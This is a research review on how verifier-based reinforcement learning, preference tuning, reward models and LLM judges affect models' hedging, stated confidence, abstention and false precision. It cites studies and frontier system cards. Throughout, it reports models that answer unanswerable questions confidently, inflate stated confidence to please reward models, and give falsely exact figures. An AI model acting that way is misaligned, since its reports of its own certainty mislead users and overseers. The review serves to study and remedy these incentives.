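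Models also give many unfounded answers without expressing any doubt, even in their reasoning. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on unanswerable questions about videos and examined about 100 made-up answers from each. Among the thinking models, a Qwen model most often expressed doubt in its reasoning but not in its answer, doing so in 24% of cases. In 87% to 99% of the made-up answers, depending on the model, the model described something that wasn't in the video. Even a user who could read the reasoning would therefore have had no warning of most of these errors.

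Hedging words are an unreliable sign of doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) looked for words that accompany expressions of uncertainty in the mathematical reasoning of four Qwen3 and R1-Distill models. "Wait" was the most frequent, at 73.0%, followed by "maybe" at 32.9%, while "perhaps" and "might" were each below 10%. But "wait" can also introduce a routine check. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each response after which the model no longer changed its answer. Sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were common before and after that point, so a model can keep writing as if it were undecided after its answer is settled.

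Counting hedging words over a whole response is more informative. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which studied how models classify classroom talk, reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more tentative words such as "might" and "could". *SELFDOUBT* (2026) computes an uncertainty score by comparing the number of hedging words with the number of words about checking. It needs a separate dictionary for each model because models use different words to express doubt. For the same reason, it is risky to use a fixed word list to compare two models, or one model before and after training.

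None of these studies counts hedges in the same model before and after RLVR. Damani and colleagues give one example of how hedging could be lost. They asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, a Lithuanian-born Frenchman, after removing the paragraphs that would have helped. The pretrained model wrote that the text didn't include his nationality, guessed Italian because the question mentioned his film *Fugitive in Trieste* and Trieste is in Italy, and gave a confidence of 80%. The model trained by exact match wrote only that he "was an American actor". Both answers were wrong, but only the first was presented as a guess. One example can't show how often this happens, but we would expect it if training favours short reasoning that goes straight to an answer.

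### Whether hedges match the model's own uncertainty

A hedge is useful only if the model uses it when it is less certain. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They asked for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses to the same question and counting how many contradicted that sentence. For each hedge, they averaged these estimates over all sentences containing it.

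This method allows a model to use hedging words in its own way. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever 90% of its samples agreed and "probably" whenever 60% did, its hedges would confuse people but would still inform anyone who knew how the model used them. Liu and Cohan found that models don't stick very closely even to their own meanings. They calculated the average confidence for each hedge GPT-5 used, and within a dataset these averages had a standard deviation of only 16% of their mean. If the mean were 80%, most hedges would fall within about 13 points of it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 8%. Confidence in individual sentences generally ran from 0 to 1, so a lack of uncertain sentences doesn't explain the narrow range.

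The meaning of a hedge also changed from task to task. When Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's hedges to predict its confidence, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 when they applied the same values to a different dataset. Larger models within a family were usually more consistent across tasks, but no better at using different hedges for different levels of confidence.

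The most dependable signal was whether a sentence contained a hedge at all. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by confidence and measured how well the rankings agreed between datasets, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 when the ranking included sentences without a hedge and 0.27 when it didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from whether it chooses "probably" or "possibly". If training removed all hedges, readers would lose the most dependable signal.

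Liu and Cohan didn't test what kind of post-training causes the mismatch, and their tasks involved little complex reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning can reduce this mismatch, according to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). Its method samples several answers from a model, uses them to estimate the model's confidence in each claim, and adds hedges that match that confidence. The model then trains on these rewritten answers and learns to say how sure it is while giving the same answers as before.

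## The separate effect of preference tuning

Many developers tune a model on preferences before they train it against a verifier, so preference tuning may cause some of the finished model's overconfidence. The reward model in RLHF learns to score responses by predicting which of two responses to the same prompt people or other models preferred. Developers usually fit these scores so that a response scoring d points above another has probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)) of being preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

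### Calibration before and after

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The ECE of its answer probabilities rose from an almost perfect 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI gave no figure for a checkpoint partway through post-training, so the rise includes the effect of any stages other than RLHF.

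*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration. It adds that the chat format contributes to the harm, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

More recently, Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B, measuring confidence by agreement between samples. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that had also been trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, because the first two versions learned from cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities, while DPO's loss does not. However, the comparison covers only a single lineage of small models.

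Training can damage a model's probabilities without damaging the confidence it states. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's probabilities. They then asked several RLHF models to state a probability with each answer. Because most of these models didn't expose their token probabilities, they compared the stated probability with agreement among ten samples. The table gives the ECE on TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), in that order.

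| Model | Agreement between samples | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.219 / 0.445 | 0.024 / 0.201 / 0.350 | 0.041 / 0.056 / 0.198 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.266 / 0.405 | 0.071 / 0.196 / 0.386 | 0.069 / 0.105 / 0.231 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.216 / 0.432 | 0.049 / 0.265 / 0.440 | 0.075 / 0.151 / 0.372 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated on all three tests for GPT-4 and Llama, but only on TriviaQA for Claude 1. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each usually helped more, much as considering alternatives helped the reasoning models Yoon and colleagues tested. But Tian and colleagues didn't measure stated confidence before RLHF, so their results don't show whether preference tuning harmed its calibration.

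### What raters and reward models do with hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training to find when models stop hedging. When prompted to express their certainty, the pretrained models used more hedges than markers of certainty such as "I'm sure". The models trained with RLHF did the opposite. The GPT-3 version with only supervised fine-tuning still used more hedges, which suggests that RLHF caused the reversal.

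The researchers then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, using questions about capital cities and 30 common ways of opening a reply. Plain statements such as "It's…" scored 4.03 on average, statements with markers of certainty scored 0.82, and hedged statements scored −1.86. Under the usual formula for converting reward scores into preferences, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements means a rater would have a more than 99% chance of choosing the plain one.

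The reward model's heavy penalty on hedges apparently amplifies a slight tendency in its preference data. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and markers of certainty in four datasets of comparisons, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Markers of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters showed no preference for them. If each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, raters rejected about 53% of hedged texts and 52% of those with markers of certainty. Some of the hedged texts may have been rejected partly because their content was worse.

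Later reward models penalize hedges even more. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four recent ones on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. It measured how often each model scored a right answer above a wrong one, with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the right answer. Adding the hedge lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The OpenAssistant model lost the least, at 9.4 points, but it was often close to chance and had little accuracy to lose. The recent models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points.

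One of the reward models tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. On grade-school mathematics problems, it scored the hedged right answer above the wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong and differed only in the hedge, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7% of the time. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI was an exception to the general pattern. On one dataset, it scored hedged wrong answers higher 63% of the time.

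The penalty also applied where a hedge would have been appropriate. On questions that the Skywork model judged wrongly, it scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Fein and colleagues almost eliminated the penalty without retraining the reward model. They averaged the model's internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, took the difference as a "hedging direction", and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. They didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so it is unknown how much hedging such training would preserve.

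Current models still give most of their wrong answers without a hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked to. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. These are finished models, so the figures don't show which stage of training caused the missing hedges.

### Reward models and stated confidence

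Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models also favour high numerical confidence. They took pairs of chosen and rejected responses from the original RewardBench and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. A low confidence was a random number from 0 to 3, and a high one was from 7 to 10. For the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the results were:

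| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Chosen response against rejected response, no confidence stated | Chosen response scored higher in 92% of pairs |
| Same chosen response with high or low confidence | High confidence scored higher in 97% |
| Same rejected response with high or low confidence | High confidence scored higher in 87% |
| Chosen response with low confidence against rejected response with high confidence | Chosen response scored higher in 41% |

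A high confidence score was therefore often enough for a worse response to be preferred. But the bias varies between models. Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO model that can also serve as a reward model, favoured high confidence in only about 60% of the identical pairs.

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO on the scores of a reward model. They write that this made calibration worse than in the supervised models they started from, but in their figures ECE rose in 11 comparisons and fell in 13, across both models, six datasets and two ways of prompting.

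Average stated confidence, inferred by adding ECE to accuracy, rose in all 24 comparisons, but higher accuracy hid the increase. The largest increase was only 2.3 percentage points because the supervised models' average stated confidence was already between 86% and almost 100%. Yaldiz and colleagues found a similar pattern in answer probabilities under GRPO.

In ordinary PPO, the prompts didn't ask the model to state its confidence, so the reward model rarely scored a stated confidence. Leng and colleagues also ran a version in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one. The table shows Llama3-8B's accuracy and ECE when it reasoned step by step. The last two rows show results for the researchers' remedies.

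| Training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 54.8% / 0.44 | 71.0% / 0.19 | 41.7% / 0.44 |
| PPO | 73.9% / 0.26 | 73.6% / 0.18 | 41.1% / 0.47 |
| PPO, with confidence requested | 74.3% / 0.26 | 71.9% / 0.27 | 40.8% / 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 77.0% / 0.19 | 73.5% / 0.16 | 43.7% / 0.43 |
| PPO-C | 76.4% / 0.15 | 71.9% / 0.12 | 46.8% / 0.33 |

On TruthfulQA, accuracy barely changed across the first three rows, but the implied average confidence rose from 86% to 88% and then to 96%. This is the most direct evidence that a reward model can inflate stated confidence when it scores that confidence. The effect was much smaller for Mistral-7B, which had a different reward model.

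The first remedy, PPO-M, changes the reward model. Further training teaches it to score a chosen response higher when the stated confidence is high, and a rejected response higher when the stated confidence is low. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and removes the confidence before scoring. It then computes

final reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the response without its confidence, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 0. A response with a score of 1 receives 2 if the model states full confidence and 0 if it states none. A response with a score of −1 receives −2 with full confidence and 0 with none.

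This discourages bluffing, but it doesn't reward accurate probabilities. The final reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best s is nearly always 0 or 10, even for a model that is 70% sure. Both remedies also judge quality by preferences rather than by reference answers, so they teach a model to be confident in responses that raters would like.

PPO-C still had the lowest ECE on all three tests in the table. Its AUROC was below that of ordinary PPO on CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA, so much of the gain came from lower confidence overall. A DPO version of the first remedy did more to separate right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, it cut the ECE of a Mistral-7B model from 0.42 to 0.19 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72.

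### Model judges as a source of reward

Language models that act as judges now supply rewards for tasks without a checkable answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used five judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific questions, with each judge scoring responses against a list of criteria. The choice of judge alone substantially changed the trained model's scores. A judge that marks down hedged answers could therefore pass that bias on to the model, although the researchers didn't test for this.

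Some LLM judges mark down hedged answers even when they are given the correct answer for reference. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding hedges to existing answers without changing their content. The table shows how often judges accepted 844 GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct.

| Judge | Without hedges | With hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.0% | 47.8% |
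| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Adding hedges barely changed human judges' accuracy, which was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them on a sample of 100 questions. Some of the added hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge might take for an abstention.

Hedges counted against a response more when a judge had to choose between responses from two models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct chose GPT-4o's response over GPT-3.5's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. Hedges had barely changed the same judge's decisions when it had a reference answer.

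Newer judges show the same tendency on open-ended answers. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models graded answers to job interview questions, and all gave the hedged versions lower scores on average. The difference ranged from 0.41 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.30 for Llama-3.3-70B, which gave confident answers 3.74 and hedged ones 2.44. Part of the difference may reflect better answers, because the paired answers weren't always identical in content. For example, one confident answer about Big-O notation, a measure of an algorithm's running time, also explains why engineers use it.

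This matters for RLVR because some projects replace the exact-match program with a model that compares the response with a reference, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did. Such a grader accepts more ways of writing a right answer, but hedging can also affect the grade it gives, so training that developers describe as verifiable can penalize hedging directly.

### Attributing overconfidence after both stages

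Suppose a model gives eight responses to the question about the divisors of 360. All eight answer 24, but four include "I think" outside the answer tags. An exact-match verifier gives every response a 1, so the group provides no learning signal for GRPO. If a reward model instead subtracts a fixed amount for the hedge and the responses are otherwise equal, each plain response has an advantage of +1 and each hedged response has an advantage of −1, whatever the size of the penalty. In practice, other differences between the responses would weaken this effect.

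A preference model can therefore discourage hedging even when the answer is right. An exact-match verifier can discourage it only indirectly, when hedged responses are wrong more often or when habits learned on other questions carry over. If a model stops hedging while its accuracy and reasoning stay the same, preference tuning is the more likely cause. Concentrated answer probabilities are harder to attribute to one kind of training, since both favour them.

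Preference tuning doesn't always make models less willing to admit ignorance. In the Tülu 3 checkpoints, preference tuning raised abstention, and RLVR then lowered it slightly. The effect depends on what the preference data reward. A dataset can favour declining an unanswerable question while still penalizing "I think" before an answer.

The order of the stages can make verifier training look more harmless than it is. If preference tuning has already removed most hedges, a comparison before and after RLVR will show little change because few hedges were left to remove. The same training might remove many hedges from a model that still used them.

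Models can state too much confidence before either preference tuning or verifier training. Leng and colleagues' supervised models were already overconfident before PPO, and the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B in Damani and colleagues' experiment was overconfident before RLVR. RLVR then raised Qwen's stated confidence further with no preference tuning in between. Verifier training can evidently have this effect without a reward model, but most of the overconfidence was there before RLVR.

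Researchers would need four versions of a model to separate the effects of preference tuning and training against verifiers (RLVR), all starting from the same supervised checkpoint: one with neither stage, one with only preference tuning, one with only RLVR, and one with both. Tülu 3's public checkpoints include all but the RLVR-only version, which would show whether RLVR reduces honesty about uncertainty more in a model that still hedges.

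## Approximate answers, ranges and false precision

A model can show uncertainty by adding a hedge to its answer or by making the answer itself less exact. If it can recall only roughly when a bridge opened, it can honestly answer "the 1880s". Guessing "1884" would be false precision, which means giving an answer more exact than the model's knowledge supports. But an exact-match verifier rejects "the 1880s" when the reference is 1884.

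### How verifiers treat approximations

Rule-based verifiers rarely accept wrong answers, but they often reject right ones that look different from the reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular verifiers on a reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right ones. On general science questions, one of the three accepted only 47% of the right answers. A verifier may, for example, fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours" because the units differ. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, also conclude that rules for matching answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones.

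Some of the answers that verifiers reject are approximations. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) re-examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had marked wrong, and 38.5% were right according to both language models used to check them. The verifier had rejected 1.3% when the reference answer was 1.27%, and 85.71 when it was 600/7. It had also rejected 18.8 because the reference answer included a degree sign.

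Most of the errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation, and even the rounded answers weren't signs that the model was unsure. A model that writes 85.71 has usually worked out 600/7 first. Giving a more exact answer doesn't always help, because the verifier also rejected 6.015625 when the reference was 6 1/64, which is the same number. Exact matching favours answers written in the same form as the reference, whether that form is more or less exact than the model's answer.

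How a verifier treats a unit or a percent sign depends on the program and its settings. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) changed the form of reference answers and recorded how often verifiers still accepted them. The table shows results for two settings of the math-verify package, one for typeset formulas and one for plain expressions, and for a program that compares cleaned-up strings.

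| Change to the reference answer | math-verify, typeset | math-verify, plain | String comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit added | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Percent sign added | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Scientific notation | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "The answer is" in front | 40% | 28% | 49% |

PyTorch's string comparison would reject "about 3.2", which Xin didn't test, just as it rejects "about 24" when the reference is 24. "Between 10 and 20" would fail against a reference of 14, because a range doesn't equal a number. A range can earn the reward only when the reference is also a range, and even then math-verify's typeset setting rejected 37.5% of equivalent ways of writing sets and intervals.

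Many verifiers allow a small numerical difference, but it is usually too small for an estimate to pass. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which trains several models to work together, uses a tolerance of one millionth and gives zero to any response without a readable number. CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier* rounds to six decimal places by default. These settings allow for a computer's rounding errors but reject 3.2 when the reference is 3.17. One of Xin's verifiers allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 for 10,000 but rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000.

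Verifiers that use a language model can be more lenient. Under the instructions in *CoSineVerifier* (2025), the verifier should accept answers that match after rounding to two decimal places and treat 16 and 16 km as the same.

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, penalises false precision. It checks each calculated number at the precision the model displays. If the true value is 0.95263, the check accepts 0.9526 but flags 0.95300, because the last two digits are wrong. It would also accept 0.953. The check never requires more digits than the inputs can determine. *EngTrace* uses this rule to evaluate solutions, but a training reward could use it too.

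### Three ways to score an uncertain year

Suppose a model's belief about the year the bridge opened is spread over a decade, and that these chances are accurate:

| 1880 | 1881 | 1882 | 1883 | 1884 | 1885 | 1886 | 1887 | 1888 | 1889 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 7% | 10% | 25% | 15% | 15% | 12% | 4% | 4% |

The next table compares four answers under three scoring rules. Exact match gives 1 for the right year. The tolerance band gives 1 for any single year within two years of the truth. The interval score, explained below, measures the quality of a range, and lower is better. A single year counts as a range of zero width.

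| Answer | Chance that it is true | Exact match | Tolerance band | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1884" | 25% | 0.25 | 0.72 | 16.9 |
| "1885" | 15% | 0.15 | 0.77 | 16.9 |
| "1882 to 1887" | 84% | 0 | 0 | 7.4 |
| "The 1880s" | 100% | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |

Under exact match, "1884" scores best on average, although it is wrong three times out of four. Under the tolerance band, "1885" scores best, because 77% of the model's belief lies between 1883 and 1887. This is a sensible central estimate, but the reader sees only a year and can't tell how rough it is. Neither method gives credit for a range, just as "A or B" earns zero reward.

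Grading answers by their distance from the truth still gives a model nothing for stating how far off it might be, because the reward applies to a single value. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) uses a reward that falls exponentially as the error grows, so a close answer scores higher than a distant one. It shows that this reward equals the average pass rate of a right-or-wrong verifier whose tolerance varies at random.

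The interval score does reward an honest range. For a range from l to u that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the range)

The table uses α = 0.2, for an 80% range, so each year by which the range misses the truth adds as much to the penalty as ten years of width. "1882 to 1887" has a width of 5 and misses by 0.24 years on average, so its penalty is 5 + 10 × 0.24 = 7.4.

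No other range of whole years scores better in this example. Starting at 1883 would narrow the range by one year, but it would add a year to the miss if the truth is 1882 or earlier. This has a 15% chance, so the expected penalty would rise by 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, which is more than the one year of width removed. Starting at 1881 would widen the range by one year but lower the expected penalty by only 10 × 0.08 = 0.8, because there is an 8% chance that the truth is 1881 or earlier.

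The same reasoning works for any belief. Raising the lower end by a small amount narrows the range by that amount but adds a penalty 2/α times as large whenever the truth lies below the range. These effects balance when the truth has an α/2 chance of falling below the range, and the same holds for falling above it. The best range therefore runs from the α/2 quantile of the model's belief to the 1 − α/2 quantile, here from the 10% point to the 90% point. (It covers 84% instead of 80% because years come in whole numbers.) A better-informed model would have a narrower belief and could score better with a shorter range.

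The interval score depends on the unit of measurement, so using it as a reward would penalise a miss of 1,000 metres a thousand times as much as the same miss expressed as 1 kilometre. GRPO would remove this difference if the interval score were the only reward, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If developers added the score to a reward for correctness, they would have to choose a common scale.

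### How often models' ranges contain the truth

Models write ranges that are much too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called FermiEval from Science Olympiad questions that ask for an order of magnitude. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is 10¹³. Across several models, ranges that should have contained the right answer 99% of the time contained the reference answer only about 65% of the time. Some of the misses may be due to errors in the reference answers, which are also estimates.

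For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to different powers of ten. They kept adding the most likely remaining power to the range until the total probability reached the requested level.

| Requested coverage | Range the model wrote | Range built from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

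The written ranges contained the truth about equally often whatever confidence level the researchers requested. The model's probabilities reflected a good deal of uncertainty that the written ranges left out. Ranges built from those probabilities were wider, but they had a worse interval score than the written ones at 90% (33.3 against 27.9, where lower is better) and a better one at 99% (191 against 238).

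Developers can correct the coverage without training the model. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the truth fell outside the ranges on one set of questions, then widened every range on new questions by a fixed amount. Coverage came close to the requested level, and the average interval score of 99% ranges fell from 293 to 119 across three models. But a uniform correction doesn't help a reader see which estimates are less reliable.

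FermiEval shows that models' numerical ranges can be badly overconfident. It doesn't show which stage of training is responsible, because it tested finished models and didn't compare any of them before and after RLVR. The models were also small, and some are now old.

### Credit for less exact answers

A grader can give credit for "the 1880s" if its reference answers include more than one level of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) introduced this idea with a question set called GRANOLA QA. For the owner of Eccles Coliseum, the question set lists "Southern Utah University", "a public university in Utah" and "a public university". The paper also proposes choosing the level of detail by sampling several responses and returning the most informative answer consistent with them.

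Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to choose how precise an answer to give. They asked each model 20 times for the dates and places of famous people's births and deaths, and found the most exact value on which at least 16 responses agreed. If the responses agreed on the year 1879 but on nothing more exact, the training answer was 1879. If they agreed on nothing, it was "I don't know". Supervised fine-tuning then taught the model to give these answers in a single attempt.

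To compare answers at different levels, they score a wrong answer −1, an abstention 0, and a right answer between 0 and 1 according to how much it narrows the possibilities. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years and take a day as the finest level, so an answer that leaves a period of w years is worth

log(1000 / w) / log(1000 × 365)

A correct decade therefore scores 0.36, a correct year 0.54 and a correct day 1. In the bridge example, "the 1880s" would score 0.36, while "1884" would score 0.25 × 0.54 − 0.75 = −0.61 on average. Naming the year would have a higher expected score than naming the decade only if the model were at least 88% sure of the year.

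The table shows accuracy and average score for dates. The middle column shows the results when the original answers are cut down to the year, which was the best fixed level of precision for these three models on the test questions.

| Model | Original answers | Cut to the year | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% / −0.24 | 75% / 0.15 | 70% / 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% / 0.20 | 84% / 0.29 | 70% / 0.38 |
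| Gemma 4 31B | 50% / −0.03 | 83% / 0.30 | 63% / 0.16 |

The first two columns measure false precision almost directly. When the researchers removed the day and month from Ministral's answers, nearly 60% of the questions it had missed became correct. The model had often given the right year but added a wrong day or month. Asking it for the most exact answer it could rely on raised accuracy only from 38% to 39%.

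Fine-tuning worked better than always stopping at the year for Ministral and Qwen, so these models had learned something about when to be exact. It worked worse for Gemma, which also abstained less often after fine-tuning. On types of question left out of training, the researchers preferred Gemma's original answer to the fine-tuned one in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of these the fine-tuned model had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

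A grader that gives credit for less exact answers also needs to measure how informative they are. When Ellinger and Groh ranked answers mainly by how well they avoided errors, a generic reply such as "an author" won more often than it lost against every model, before and after fine-tuning. A model trained on that ranking could score well with answers that contain almost no information.

### Several answers with probabilities

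When the possible answers are names or diagnoses rather than points on a scale, a model can list several. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with a confidence. Their reward adds one point for each right answer and subtracts the average Brier score of the three confidences. This extends a method for scoring a single confidence to a list.

On medical cases with more than one acceptable diagnosis, a model given this training averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three, compared with 0.62 across three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLVR. The first diagnosis in the list was less accurate than a single answer from the RLVR model (43% against 50%), but its confidence was far better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 instead of 0.34.

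The method worked less well on HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed. The ECE of the first answer was 0.31, better than the 0.48 of ordinary RLVR but much worse than the 0.13 that Puri and colleagues got by training for one answer and one confidence. They found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of the three answers had to be right, but one was right less than 30% of the time. Lower totals would have received a higher reward, but the model didn't learn to give them during training.

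For the bridge, an honest list would be 1884 at 25%, 1885 at 15% and 1886 at 15%, which leaves 45% for other years. A model whose probabilities for those three years added up to 100% would still be overconfident, even though it no longer gave a single year as the answer. A range would also express this uncertainty more briefly than a list.

### Whether RLVR causes false precision

None of these studies measures false precision in the same model before and after RLVR, so the support for this part of the hypothesis is the incentive argument. Suppose half of a model's responses about the bridge say "1884" and half say "the 1880s". If the reference is 1884, GRPO makes "1884" more likely. If the reference is another year, every response scores zero and the question has no effect, so neither case makes "the 1880s" more likely.

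How strongly this affects a real model depends on the training questions. Most RLVR problems in mathematics have an answer that the model can calculate, so an exact figure is the honest reply. Training on them would cause false precision only if the habit of giving exact figures spread to questions about dates and quantities, as the habit of answering can spread to unanswerable questions. Training on questions that allow only a very rough estimate, such as the number of pennies, would have little effect because an exact figure, like a random guess at a birthday, would rarely be correct and so would rarely be rewarded.

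In the closest experiment, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) varied the verifier's tolerance on problems with exact answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes training models to add and subtract decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. After training with an exact verifier, Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave the exact answer 86% of the time and OLMo3-7B 94%. When the verifier also accepted answers within 10% of the truth, these rates were 69% and 54%. By about step 50, the looser verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the models had little left to learn from it. Accepting errors on only one side of the truth made the results even worse, although the accepted range was half as wide.

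A generous tolerance can remove the incentive to calculate carefully. An answer that is 5% off but written to three decimal places also gets full marks, and those digits are false precision if the model can't justify them. Egashira and colleagues measured how often the answers were exactly right, not whether the models wrote more digits than they could justify.

To test the hypothesis, researchers could start from a checkpoint that still gives approximate answers when it is unsure. They would train three copies on the same questions about dates and quantities, rewarding one for exact matches, another for answers within a tolerance band, and the third for correct ranges or less exact answers. A fourth copy, fine-tuned on the exact reference answers without reinforcement learning, would show how much of the effect comes from seeing exact answers alone. A separate training run on mathematics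 would test whether the habit of giving exact answers when unsure spreads between subjects.

The test questions should be new and shouldn't mention precision. Based on Ellinger and Groh's method, the researchers could count an answer as falsely precise when it is more exact than the value most of the model's samples share. This count could mislead, because RLVR tends to make samples agree even when they are wrong. The researchers should also compare how often each copy's answers are right as written with how often they become right when cut back to the year or decade. A widening gap would be evidence of growing false precision. Asking each copy for an 80% range would show whether it could still express the uncertainty when prompted.

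## What frontier models show

Most of the controlled experiments have used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Developers train their largest models with far more reinforcement learning, so any damage to honesty could be worse there. They also use other kinds of training that could repair it, and they disclose little about how they combine them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training in two short paragraphs. OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but it doesn't give the share of the reward that came from verifiers or say whether abstaining was rewarded.

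Evidence from finished models can settle only part of the question, because these models have been through several kinds of training. If they all guessed at everything, possible causes would include verifiers, preference tuning and imitation of reasoning traces. If some of them abstain well or give useful probabilities, large-scale reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably leave a model less honest about uncertainty, although later training may have repaired the damage.

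### From o3 to GPT-5-mini

Concern about reasoning models grew in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The card compares them with the older reasoning model o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The table is based on the assumption that OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, so the remainder is the share to which the model gave no definite answer.

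| Model | SimpleQA: right / wrong / no answer | PersonQA: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% / 44% / 9% | 47% / 16% / 37% |
| o3 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 59% / 33% / 8% |
| o4-mini | 20% / 79% / 1% | 36% / 48% / 16% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered 29 percentage points more of the questions than o1 did. Right answers rose by 12 points and wrong answers by 17, so only about 41% of the extra answers were right, compared with 75% of o1's answers. OpenAI likewise observed that o3 made more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less.

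We would expect this from a reward that encourages any guess with a chance of being right. But o1 had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research.

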